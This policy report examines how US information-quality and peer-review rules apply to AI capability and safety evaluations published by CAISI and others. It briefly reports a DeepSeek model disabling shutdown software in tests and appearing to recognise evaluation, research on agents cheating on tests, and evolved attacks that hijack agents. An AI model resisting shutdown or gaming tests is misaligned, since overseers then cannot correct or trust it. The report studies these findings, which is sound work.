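# Quality standards and agency review for AI capability and safety evaluations used in policy

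## What AI evaluations are and how they reach policy

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how safely it behaves, with a stated method and a reported result. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. AI developers publish evaluation results when they release a model. Governments publish them too, in Britain through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and in the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is a small testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, according to NIST's list of the center's publications, and by October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence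 (CAISSI). Most of its published work carries the name CAISI.

Officials rely on AI evaluation results when they decide what agencies may buy, which foreign models to warn about and what a new law should require. Since 2002, US agencies have been subject to general quality rules for the information they publish. The rules call for pre-dissemination review, in which an agency checks information before releasing it, and they let an affected person file a request for correction afterwards. They predate today's AI models, and how well they fit AI test results is far from settled.

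In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured, let alone of whether the measurement was valid. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim someone draws from it, and most disputes about AI test results are about validity.

### From a task to an official decision

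In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares its success rate with those of other models on a benchmark called ExploitBench. The tester supplies a vulnerability (a software flaw), and the model has to produce a complete exploit, the code that turns the flaw into a working attack. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, so the first choice in the evaluation, which task to set, already limits what the score can measure.

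Evaluators also choose the conditions of the test. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools the model can use, the budgets and the scoring code. The token budget limits how much text the model may process on each attempt (tokens are the units of text that models read and write). A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, so a failure shows only that the model did not do the task within that limit.

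Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, and it can change results substantially. CAISI saw this effect when it studied attacks that hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It built a system that uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for increasingly effective attacks. In slides from March, NIST (2026) reports that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt.

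Scoring can also introduce errors, because a scoring program that checks only the final output may count a shortcut as a success. CAISI has published research on agents that try to cheat on standardised tests.

An official can learn very little from a success rate without something to compare it with, and the tester picks the comparison. The Kimi K3 chart shows several models side by side with 95% confidence intervals, a standard way of showing statistical uncertainty. Keller and colleagues complain that many reports omit such intervals and that many also lack a human baseline, without which readers cannot tell how a model's score compares with a competent person's.

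Someone then states what the score means. NIST captions the chart "Higher success rate indicates greater cyber capability." That may well be true, but the chart covers one task, building an exploit from a known flaw, while the caption is about cyber capability in general. Keller and colleagues describe the general problem using a simpler example, in which a benchmark measures accuracy at answering maths problems but the claim is about mathematical reasoning.

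The last step, in which a finding reaches officials, is easier to see in a related example. NIST has also described a model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite that finding in a joint report of November 2026. They also cite a test by an American developer, unnamed in that passage, which found that Zhipu's model could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model. The committees conclude from this that Chinese models no longer trail safely six months behind in critical areas of national security. Among other measures, they recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models American organisations are running, and penalising developers who illicitly extract capabilities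 from American models.

By this point, a test of exploit-building is being used to compare two countries' AI capabilities. Each broader claim needs evidence beyond the original score. Whether a model is the "most cyber-capable open-weight model" depends on which other models the testers ran. To show that it is "comparable to Mythos Preview", testers need to have given both models a similar harness, budget and elicitation effort.

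### Who publishes results, and what they want

A developer publishes its results mainly in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. Nobody knows the model better or has fuller access to it, but the developer also has a product to sell, which gives it a reason to prefer high capability scores and reassuring safety scores. The incentive reverses when a developer tests a competitor's model, as the American company that measured Zhipu's model did.

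Government testers have no product to sell, but CAISI's mission goes well beyond measurement. The focus areas in NIST's slides include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and tracking strategic competition with China. CAISI also depends on the companies it tests. Under its memoranda of understanding, frontier developers give it privileged access to models before and after release and waive the terms of service that would stop it from attacking those models. The two sides share results confidentially. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to testing before deployment. These arrangements probably skew what the public sees, since CAISI can test and write about a Chinese model that anyone can download without needing anyone's cooperation.

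The center's independence from the White House is also in doubt. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two anonymous former officials who said that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The article also reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Critics told AP that findings might be softened to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had confirmed the report.

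Independent evaluators need access, funding and an audience, and each can compromise them. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested a DeepSeek model in October 2026. It disclosed that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or access beyond the public interface, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. That removes one obvious source of pressure, but it also means Fangcun saw only what any paying customer could see.

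Some publishers do not fit neatly into any of these types. Scale AI, a company, built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in partnership with the government center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 questions, curated by experts and reviewed by doctoral-level evaluators, and that the best of roughly 30 models tested reached about 67% accuracy. Scale keeps the questions as a held-out test set, hidden from the public and from developers, to prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions.

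DualChem also has a validity problem. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to learn how much "uplift" a novice gets from a model, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. But accuracy on questions measures the model's answers, not what a novice could do with them. Keller and colleagues list measuring such uplift among the field's open problems.

### Four routes into policy

A government can order the assessment of particular models. In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration assigned CAISI to research Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". CAISI has since published evaluations of several DeepSeek models. The mandate specifies the country and the fault to look for, and it leaves publication to the agency's discretion. An evaluation under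 such a mandate can be honest, but readers who want to know whether American models have comparable faults will have to find a test of those models.

Evaluations can also reach policy through federal procurement, a less visible route that may matter more. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys centrally for the US government, runs a platform called USAi, which it presents as a place for agencies to try out AI models before making procurement decisions. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA with evaluation. The work will include guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring how they perform afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). MeriTalk reports that CAISI will also select and interpret benchmarks, which gives it a say in what counts as a good model for federal work.

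Under the Action Plan's procurement clause, the government should contract only with developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This sense of "objective", which describes what a model writes, is easy to confuse with objectivity in the information quality rules, which is a property of what an agency publishes.

Developers act on their own results through safety thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which a company adds safeguards or withholds a model. Mythos Preview is a recent example of a withheld model, although a company may make that decision either by judgement at release or by a threshold set beforehand. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner say the model was "deemed too dangerous for general release" five months before the test of Zhipu's model. Much of the alarm in their account comes from comparing Zhipu's model with one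 that its developer had withheld, so any weakness in the developer's judgement carries over into theirs.

Testing is currently voluntary, but legislation could make it compulsory. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but has not released it publicly, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30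 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Gottheimer has a second bill, the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. It sorts models by origin, so no test score would change whether a model is barred. This fits Qian's argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American policy on Chinese AI follows perceived threats more than benchmarks. She points out that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or winning. The House committees' foreword partly supports her argument, since it opens with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones and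 turns to test results only later. But the committees do use those results to argue that the lag has closed in cybersecurity. Evaluations seem to give officials reasons and occasionally change the terms of a debate, though it is much harder to show that a score has decided one.

### Objectivity, reproducibility and transparency in US rules

In an appropriations act for 2001, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue quality guidelines for information that federal agencies publish. Each agency then had to write its own guidelines. NIST's definitions mostly follow OMB's.

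Objectivity covers both substance and presentation. The information itself must be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and scientific or statistical results must come from sound methods. The agency must also present the information accurately, clearly, completely and without bias, and in proper context. A correct success rate can therefore fall short of the standard if the agency presents it in a way that suggests a much broader conclusion than it supports.

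Reproducibility means that information is "capable of being substantially reproduced, subject to an acceptable degree of imprecision". The rules allow less imprecision for more important information. Under NIST's standard, analytic results are reproducible if an independent analysis of the original or supporting data, using identical methods, would generate similar results. Because the information only has to be "capable" of being reproduced, the definition does not require that anyone has actually done the analysis.

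The explanatory text accompanying OMB's guidelines describes transparency as openness about the data, assumptions, analytic methods and statistical procedures behind a result, though the guidelines do not formally define the term. OMB reasoned that an agency that is open enough about all four should also meet the reproducibility standard. The guidelines also single out influential scientific information, which an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions.

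### Three kinds of check

People say that somebody has "reproduced" an AI result when they may mean any of three different things.

| Check | What stays the same | What is new | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysing the recorded outputs | Tasks, model, outputs and method of analysis | The analyst | The saved outputs and the scoring method |
| Re-running the test | Tasks, harness and model | The outputs | The tasks, the harness and the same version of the model |
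| Testing the claim with new tasks | The claim and the model | The tasks | Access to the model, and fresh tasks that bear on the claim |

NIST's test for analytic results asks only for the first. An evaluation could satisfy it completely and still support a false claim.

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its model solved 90 of 100 algebra problems and announces that the model has mastered school algebra. An outside analyst applies the same marking key to the saved answers and also counts 90. She then writes 100 new problems of the same kind and difficulty, and the model solves 55. The original problems had been in the training data, so the first score mostly measured recall. Re-running the old test would probably have produced a score close to 90 again and seemed to confirm the developer's claim.

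Suppose instead that the model had only ever run on the developer's own servers, and that the developer had withdrawn it before she wrote her new problems. She can still count the saved answers and get 90, but without the developer's help she cannot re-run the old problems or try the new ones, which would have exposed the claim. With an open-weight model, anyone who kept a copy, along with the harness and the tasks, can run the test again years later. The permanence of downloaded models makes their test results much easier to check, although the House committees treat it as a danger, and for security it may be one.

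Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek's model show how a small change to the task can alter the result. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, The Straits Times reports. Re-analysing the data could confirm both figures, but the broad claim that the model resists being shut down does not hold when that instruction is added. A narrower claim about what the model does without the instruction might hold. Fangcun was cautious even about that, because the model often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated and might behave differently in ordinary use.

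## United States rules on the quality of published government science

US rules on the quality of published science apply to federal agencies but not to private groups, such as Fangcun, that publish test results. Congress and the White House have built up these rules since 2000 in a short statute, a set of guidelines, a bulletin on peer review, a memorandum and an executive order. The later documents add to the earlier ones without replacing them, so an agency has to read them together.

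### The statute and the 2002 guidelines

OMB's guidelines stem from the Information Quality Act, an appropriations provision that Congress passed in December 2000. The Act sets no quality standards itself, but it requires agencies to report to OMB on the complaints they receive. Some federal bodies fall outside the Act. *Information Quality Act* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, gives the example of contractor-run federal laboratories, including those that do national defence research.

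OMB's guidelines took effect on 1 October 2002, and their scope depends on two definitions. "Information" means facts or data in any medium, including web pages, but not clearly labelled opinions or outside material that an agency only links to. "Dissemination" means distribution to the public that an agency starts or sponsors. This excludes press releases, archival records and anything that stays inside government, according to *Information Quality Act*, a reference guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. The exclusion of press releases matters because agencies often make their boldest claims about a finding there, and readers can use the process to challenge the report but not the press release.

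The guidelines define quality as objectivity, utility (usefulness to the intended users) and integrity (protection from unauthorised access or tampering). Agencies should review information before releasing it so that they can substantiate its quality, usually through documentation. OMB accepted from the start that this costs money and that agencies should weigh the cost against the benefit. Agencies can temporarily waive the standards in emergencies, such as an imminent threat to public health or homeland security.

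OMB presumes that data and analysis are objective in substance if they have passed formal, independent, external peer review. A challenger needs a persuasive case to overturn this presumption. The presumption is generous, since peer reviewers usually read an analysis without re-running it. OMB considered making agencies confirm influential results but rejected the idea as "too stringent", which helps explain why the rules require only that results be reproducible.

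### Three tiers of review

The 2002 guidelines set a higher standard for influential information than for other information. In December 2004, OMB issued its Peer Review Bulletin, which generally required peer review of influential scientific information and set stricter requirements for a higher tier.

| Tier | Test | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information | Facts or data that an agency distributes to the public, unless an exclusion applies | The agency's own review, in proportion to the likely use |
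| Influential scientific information | A clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions | The agency's own review and peer review, in a form the agency chooses |
| Highly influential scientific assessments | A possible impact above $500 million in any one year, or an assessment that is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies | Peer review under stricter rules on who may review, with public comment where feasible and a written response from the agency |

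In the middle tier, agencies have considerable freedom to choose the form of review, after considering how new and complex the science is, how much it matters to a decision and what the review would cost. When selecting reviewers, they must look for expertise, a balance of views and independence from the work. A public report gives the reviewers' names and affiliations, along with either their verbatim comments or a summary of the group's views that includes any dissent. An agency can skip these steps if the information has already had adequate peer review, and OMB generally presumes that official National Academy of Sciences reports meet this condition.

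Meeting the $500 million threshold is only one way for an assessment to qualify for the top tier. An assessment with no measurable economic impact also qualifies if the agency or the head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that oversees these rules, considers it novel or controversial. The tier covers only a "scientific assessment", which evaluates a body of knowledge and typically draws on several inputs. A single experiment therefore probably doesn't qualify, however large its consequences.

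For these assessments, the sponsoring agency's scientists normally cannot be reviewers. An exception can be made for a scientist from another agency in the same department who has essential expertise and no management or policy role, if the department's secretary or deputy secretary approves it in writing. Where feasible, the agency publishes the draft for comment and holds a public meeting that the reviewers attend. It must then state publicly where it agrees or disagrees with the reviewers and what it will do in response to their report.

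The Bulletin's many exemptions include time-sensitive health and safety information, routine statistics, and certain information about national security, foreign affairs or trade negotiations when review would interfere with the need for secrecy or speed. An agency head can also waive or defer peer review for a compelling reason. However, agencies must post a review plan for each influential item they expect to publish, so outsiders can sometimes object to a weak review before it happens.

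### When a result counts as influential

The agency usually decides which tier its work belongs in. Many agencies had copied the definition of "influential" from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) into their own guidelines, which gave their staff little help in applying it. In response, OMB used memorandum M-19-15, *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2019), to tell agencies to list the specific types of influential information they produce and to explain how to recognise influence on a policy decision.

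Under M-19-15, information is influential when it is "a principal basis" for a federal decision-maker's choice. The agency has to consider the decision without the information. The information is influential if officials would then find it difficult to reach the same decision, or if the decision would lose its fundamental scientific, financial or statistical support.

Suppose an agency bans a software product because it failed a security test and because a hostile government owns its maker. If the agency would have banned the product over its ownership alone, the test result need not count as influential. Otherwise, the test is a principal basis for the ban, and the agency must have it peer reviewed and publicly describe the method in enough detail for others to reproduce the analysis. The same test report could therefore face different requirements depending on the agency's other reasons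 for the ban. OMB accepts this and notes that even a very important decision may rest partly on information that isn't influential.

The principal basis test is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time, but it gives agencies an incentive to list more reasons for a decision, which makes it easier to claim that no single one was decisive. The test is also hard to apply when OMB wants it applied. Managers are supposed to classify information while staff are still producing it, but the test concerns a decision that may come much later and from a different agency. A manager could put a result in the ordinary tier in good faith and turn out to be wrong a year later. The broader 2002 definition still applies and also covers important private decisions, so information can be influential even when no federal decision is involved.

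M-19-15 also expanded the expectations for peer review. Agencies should ask reviewers to examine the objectivity of the underlying data and how far the conclusions depend on the assumptions. If influential information changes significantly after review, the agency should have it reviewed again. The Office of Management and Budget's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), a set of answers to agencies' questions, later left it to agencies to decide what "significantly" means. Adopting the reviewers' own suggestions, for instance, would not necessarily require another review.

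### Outside information and confidential data

Agencies often rely on outside work, and the guidelines apply to it when an agency uses it in a way that appears to represent the agency's own views, for example to support a regulation, a risk assessment or a policy. OMB's examples of such work are journal articles, industry data, figures from foreign governments and purchased records of credit-card transactions. If an agency bases influential information on an outside source, it should tell the public what the data cover, how the source produced them and whatever else people need to reproduce the agency's conclusions. The Peer Review Bulletin also applies to third-party data and models.

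An agency can't avoid the rules by relying on a company's figures instead of its own. But reasonable officials could disagree about whether an outside figure "appears to represent the agency's views" when a report repeats it as background and draws no explicit conclusion from it.

Sometimes the agency cannot see the underlying data either. According to OMB, it may still use such research when published and peer-reviewed, but it remains responsible for assessing whether the data are fit for the purpose. An agency would probably struggle to do that thoroughly from a summary.

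Under M-19-15, agencies should release any specialised computer code they used in an analysis, where law and policy allow. For results from a statistical model or machine learning, they should at least disclose the methods, design parameters, algorithms and assumptions. OMB was thinking of AI as a tool for producing government information. Testing an AI model raises somewhat different questions, because the agency often did not build the model and may not know how it works.

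Privacy, trade secrets, intellectual property and other confidentiality protections take precedence over reproducibility. An agency that withholds data or methods for these reasons must carry out and document "especially rigorous robustness checks". A robustness check repeats the analysis with something changed to see whether the conclusion still holds.

Suppose an agency uses confidential hospital records to estimate that a chemical raises the rate of asthma by 20%. It can't publish the records, but it can repeat the analysis without the largest hospital, and again with a different adjustment for smoking, and publish every estimate. If they all fall between 17% and 23%, readers have some reason to trust the finding. If the estimate drops to 2% without the largest hospital, readers know that nearly all of the effect came from that hospital. The agency still has to disclose its specific data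 sources, quantitative methods and assumptions.

These checks help, but they are a weak substitute for independent analysis, because the agency runs them and reports the results itself. OMB also lets each agency decide what kinds of check to use and how much detail to publish. Re-analysis would not reveal that the hospitals had recorded asthma wrongly. Held-out test sets in AI create a similar difficulty, since publishing the questions would spoil them. OMB encourages agencies to consider tiered access, in which the public gets a masked or aggregated version of the data and authorised researchers can work with the fuller version under controls. This seems more promising, because somebody outside the agency can then check the result.

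### Gold Standard Science

President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on 23 May 2025. The White House text opens with three reasons for the order: public confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over five years, most researchers believed that science faced a reproducibility crisis, and the federal government had contributed to the loss of trust. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), a response from a federation of societies in the behavioural and brain sciences, addresses the first claim. It cites Pew surveys in which trust was still lower than before the pandemic but had begun to rise again, which is compatible with an overall decline over five years.

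The order defines Gold Standard Science by nine tenets, which appear in guides such as the University of Houston's *Gold Standard Science* and the University of Texas Libraries' *Gold Standard Science*. Scientists should conduct science in a way that is:

1. reproducible
2. transparent
3. open about error and uncertainty
4. collaborative and interdisciplinary
5. sceptical of its own findings and assumptions
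6. designed so that evidence could falsify its hypotheses
7. subject to unbiased peer review
8. willing to accept negative results as positive outcomes
9. free of conflicts of interest

The information quality rules already included reproducibility, transparency and peer review. Most of the other tenets concern how scientists do research, whereas the older rules deal mainly with what an agency publishes. Some of these tenets will be awkward to apply. For example, an unemployment rate is a measurement and doesn't test a hypothesis, so it isn't obvious what falsifiability would require of the people who calculate it.

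The order also strengthens the duty to disclose. Agency heads must publish the data, analyses and conclusions behind influential scientific information, and the models used to produce it, including source code where applicable. The duty applies only as far as is practicable and within the agency's authority. It does not override legal prohibitions on disclosure or policies that protect national security, sensitive personal information and confidential business information. These exceptions resemble the ones in OMB's guidelines, so the order probably affects data that agencies could already have released more than data they had grounds to withhold.

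The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) followed with guidance on 23 June 2025. Agencies had 60 days to report publicly on how they were applying the tenets, according to the White House's *OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science* (2025). The guidance promotes public data repositories, standard metadata (structured descriptions of a dataset) and automation, as MeriTalk's *OSTP Unveils Agency Data AI Guidelines for Gold Standard Science* reports. Many agencies have since published their plans, which the American Institute of Physics says generally build on existing practices.

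Most of the controversy is about enforcement. Under the order, each agency head designates a senior appointee to run the process for evaluating alleged violations, which can lead to the correction of scientific information. Critics worry that an appointee could use this process to override the agency's scientists. Almost every study has some uncertainty or an assumption open to question, so an official who disliked a finding could nearly always allege that it violated one of the tenets. Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told AIP that agencies created scientific integrity policies mainly to keep political influence out of science, and that the OSTP guidance did not emphasise this at all.

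The order also rolled back some protections. It revoked a January 2021 presidential memorandum on scientific integrity and returned agencies to the policies in force on 19 January 2021 until new ones replaced them, according to *White House Issues ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’ Executive Order*, a summary by the American engineering society ASME.

OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, answered critics in an op-ed, writing that people appointed to represent the public have a responsibility to help direct research that taxpayers pay for. Supporters can also point to the order's requirement that agency heads encourage the consideration of dissenting views and protect employees from efforts to suppress those views. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that welcomed the order, notes this requirement in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts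 the reproducibility crisis*.

Kratsios's answer is strongest on what the government should study and how much it should spend, because elected governments have always decided those things. It is weaker on whether a particular analysis is correct, because winning an election doesn't give anyone better information about that. The older system wasn't free of politics either, since M-19-15 already required agencies to show their draft answers to correction requests to OMB, which is part of the president's office. The critics describe what appointees could do, and checking whether appointees do it would require collecting the corrections made under the order and counting how many the responsible scientists opposed.

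### How the correction process has worked

Agencies had often taken a year or more to answer requests for correction, so M-19-15 set a limit of 120 days unless the requester agrees to a longer wait. The agency's response should address each argument about data quality and should not discuss policy. A requester can appeal a refusal, and officials who did not write the first response should decide the appeal.

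Agencies need only correct information to the degree they think appropriate, given its nature and timeliness. If a new study appears after publication, OMB lets the agency wait for its next scheduled revision. The agency can also refer someone who requests a correction to an earlier peer review or round of public comment that dealt with the same point.

GAO examined 30 agencies and found 87 correction requests on their websites for fiscal years 2010 to 2014. The Department of the Interior, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Health and Human Services together received 61 of these requests. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, received eight.

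| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| No correction | 59 |
| Partial correction | 15 |
| Full correction | 11 |
| Pending in November 2015 | 2 |

Partial corrections typically clarified a sentence or added a heading but left the underlying data unchanged. Full corrections could also be small. For example, the patent office replaced a mislabelled image in its database two weeks after a member of the public pointed it out. In a more substantive dispute, a trade association challenged the data behind advertisements about lead poisoning in children, and EPA and the housing department took more than 18 months to reply that they would change nothing. Requesters appealed in 19 cases, and by November 2015 none of the appeals had led to a correction.

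Agencies dealt with 15 of the 59 refused requests through another process, such as public comment on a proposed regulation. Others concerned matters in litigation or documents outside the Act, and some requests may have been wrong, so the 59 refusals should not be counted as 59 errors that agencies declined to fix. The requesters are also far from a random sample of readers. Trade associations and advocacy groups made 50 of the 87 requests and private citizens made 16, so agencies mostly review information that some organised group dislikes.

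The low total is just as hard to interpret. EPA officials told GAO that their data had become more robust because they considered a wider range of views before publication. A former head of OMB's regulatory office thought people had lost interest after courts declined to enforce the Act. Either explanation would produce few requests, so the count can't distinguish between them. It also omits errors that nobody challenged and errors that agencies caught before publication. To estimate how often agencies publish mistakes, researchers would have to check a sample of publications, including ones that drew no complaint.

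The counts of requests are also unreliable. Eight agencies had posted a different number of requests than they reported to OMB. The Department of Agriculture, for example, had posted three and reported eight. An earlier GAO review found that the total fell from more than 24,000 in fiscal year 2003 to 62 the next year, mainly because the Federal Emergency Management Agency and two other agencies stopped classifying routine matters, such as changes to flood insurance maps, as requests under the Act.

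The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has since compiled figures on correction requests for fiscal years 2003 to 2023 in its *Information Quality Act of 2000*. Large regulatory agencies again account for a high share of the requests. Data on who made the requests begin in 2019, and professional societies made none between then and 2023, although their members are probably among the people best able to spot a technical error. OMB warns readers not to draw conclusions about trends, because agencies kept records differently over the years and OMB changed how it collected them. The figures also end too early to include a correction request that NIST received in 2025.

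### Whether anyone can enforce the rules

A person whose appeal fails has so far had no further recourse, because attempts to get courts to review agencies' compliance with the Act have been "uniformly unsuccessful", according to ACUS. In the leading case, *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt industry trade group sought the data behind government statements about salt and blood pressure. A federal appeals court held that the group lacked standing, meaning that it had not suffered the kind of legal injury that entitles someone to sue. In the court's view, the Act gives no individual a right to information that is correct.

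Other courts reached the same result for different reasons. The Act contains no right to sue, so challengers have relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. In *Styrene Information and Research Center v. Sebelius* (2013), a district court found that the law leaves it to the agency's discretion whether to make a correction. In *Single Stick v. Johanns* (2009), another found that refusing a correction is not a final agency action, because the refusal does not change anyone's rights or obligations. OMB also wrote into the Peer Review Bulletin that the bulletin creates no enforceable rights.

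People can still challenge a regulation in court by arguing that the agency relied on bad evidence. But when an agency publishes a report warning the public about a product without issuing a regulation, the company may suffer real harm and have only the agency's own correction process to turn to.

A bill before Congress, H.R. 6329, the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, would tighten the rules. OMB would have a year to update its guidelines, and agencies another year to update theirs. When agencies develop rules or guidance, any influential information they rely on would have to be the best reasonably available and fit for its purpose. Agencies would also have to publish the "critical factual material" behind each rule or guidance document no later than the document itself. An agency that withheld material, for example because of copyright or a legal ban on disclosure, would have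 to explain why and describe what it was doing to widen access.

Lisa McClain, the Republican who introduced the bill, argues that agencies have imposed billion-dollar regulations "behind closed doors" and with bad data, according to the House Oversight Committee's *House Passes Oversight Committee Legislation to Improve Information Access* (2026). Her bill would make it much easier to check the evidence for a regulation. It would do less for a test report published separately from any rule or guidance, because the new duties apply only to information connected with those. The bill also has no clause allowing people to sue over a refused correction, and it gives agencies no extra money to carry it out.

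The House passed the Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025 on 24 February 2026 by 362 votes to 1, according to The Lobby News. The Senate received it the next day and referred it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Congress Docket listed no further action as of June 2026.

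## How NIST reviews its publications, and whether the rules reach AI evaluations

CAISI is part of NIST, so unless Congress tightens the law, anyone who doubts a published CAISI result has to work within NIST's own procedures. Several people at NIST check a scientific paper before it is published. But NIST classes much of its science as research communications, which its information quality guidelines don't cover, so a reader who finds a mistake may have no formal right to a correction. CAISI's evaluations could plausibly count as research communications or fall under the guidelines.

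### The Editorial Review Board

A NIST scientist who wants to publish a paper first needs approval from the Editorial Review Board, even if some co-authors work elsewhere. According to NIST, five people typically read the manuscript: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a board member known as the sponsor. The board's chair then makes a quick final check before approving it.

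Together, the five readers check technical quality, editorial quality and NIST policy. In its description of the process, NIST doesn't specify who checks what, but presumably the technical reviewers concentrate on the methods and the sponsor on policy. The review is meant to ensure that the data support the conclusions, the figures and tables are correct, and the results are reliable within an acceptable uncertainty.

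NIST's review is closer to internal quality control than to independent peer review. Two of the five readers are managers in the author's own part of NIST. Outside reviewers are optional, so a report that NIST publishes itself may not have any. Papers submitted to a journal also go through the journal's peer review.

Authors can contest a rejection. NIST's *Summary Report on Scientific Integrity*, most of which dates from about 2011, explains that the board must recommend changes that would make the paper acceptable. An author who disagrees can raise the matter with the chair and ultimately appeal to NIST's director. These appeals don't help a reader who thinks the board was too lenient.

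NIST treats a measurement as incomplete without a quantitative statement of its uncertainty. A laboratory that reports a sample's mass as 10.02 grams must also state the uncertainty, say 0.01 grams either way. How to do this for an AI model's success rate is less obvious. A confidence interval like those on the Kimi K3 chart normally reflects chance variation, but a weak harness could lower the score by much more than the interval's margin of error.

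NIST's policy is also not to evaluate commercial products except under a formal agreement. Authors should avoid trade names where they can, and add a disclaimer if they must mention a product. CAISI's work does not clearly fit this policy. It has agreements with several American developers, but NIST's March 2026 slides on its partnerships list no Chinese developer as a partner, and they include two CAISI publications about DeepSeek.

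The policy doesn't specify who the other party to the agreement must be, so an agreement with another federal agency, such as GSA, might be enough. NIST could also argue that the White House's instruction to study Chinese models takes precedence, or that a model anyone can download for free isn't a commercial product. The last argument seems the weakest, since developers of open-weight models often also sell access to them.

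### What NIST's guidelines leave out

NIST last updated its information quality guidelines on 8 July 2026. They exclude testimony to Congress, in addition to the government-wide exclusions. They exclude press releases that announce information NIST has published elsewhere, so they arguably still cover a finding that appeared only in a press release.

The exclusion of "fundamental research communications" matters more. A separate item on the list excludes scholarly and technical publications, research data, research code, findings and reports that NIST's employees, contractors or grantees publish. Because NIST's main business is research, these exclusions leave out much of its science. The scientific information still covered includes reference data and materials, economic impact studies, exhibits and websites.

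The term "fundamental research communication" comes from the Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), an order on how employees communicate with the public. The order covers publications, speeches and media coverage, and expressly does not address the requirements of the Information Quality Act. The *Open Science Petition* (2010) from PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, quotes the order's definition of the term, which covers official communications that deal with "the products of basic or applied research". PEER calls the category a limited "carve-out" for scientists. NIST now uses the category to decide which of its science the quality guidelines cover, although the order did not establish it for that purpose.

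NIST still expects research communications to meet its quality standards and sends them all through the Editorial Review Board, so the exclusion shouldn't weaken internal review. But outsiders lose the right to use the correction process.

NIST must review the scientific information that the guidelines cover, but the method and amount of review can vary. A supervisor might read every item or only a sample, and a program can also rely on checklists, colleagues or public comments. NIST decides how much review is appropriate by weighing the importance of the information against the time and resources available.

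The guidelines also state that, as a non-regulatory agency, NIST does not currently produce or sponsor any influential scientific information, so it has no peer-review agenda to post. This reasoning is weak because another agency can base a decision on NIST's work, and information can also count as influential through its effect on important private decisions. Without an agenda, outsiders also have no planned review to object to.

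### How to ask NIST for a correction

Any "affected person" can request a correction. The term covers anyone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by the information, including companies and other organisations, regardless of nationality. A Chinese developer could therefore probably challenge a test of its model, and so could an American company that had relied on the result.

Someone requesting a correction has to identify the information, explain how it affects them and show which quality standard the information fails to meet. They also have the burden of proving that a correction is needed and what it should be. That could be very hard with an AI evaluation if NIST had not released the prompts or the model's outputs. A developer might think its score was too low but be unable to show why.

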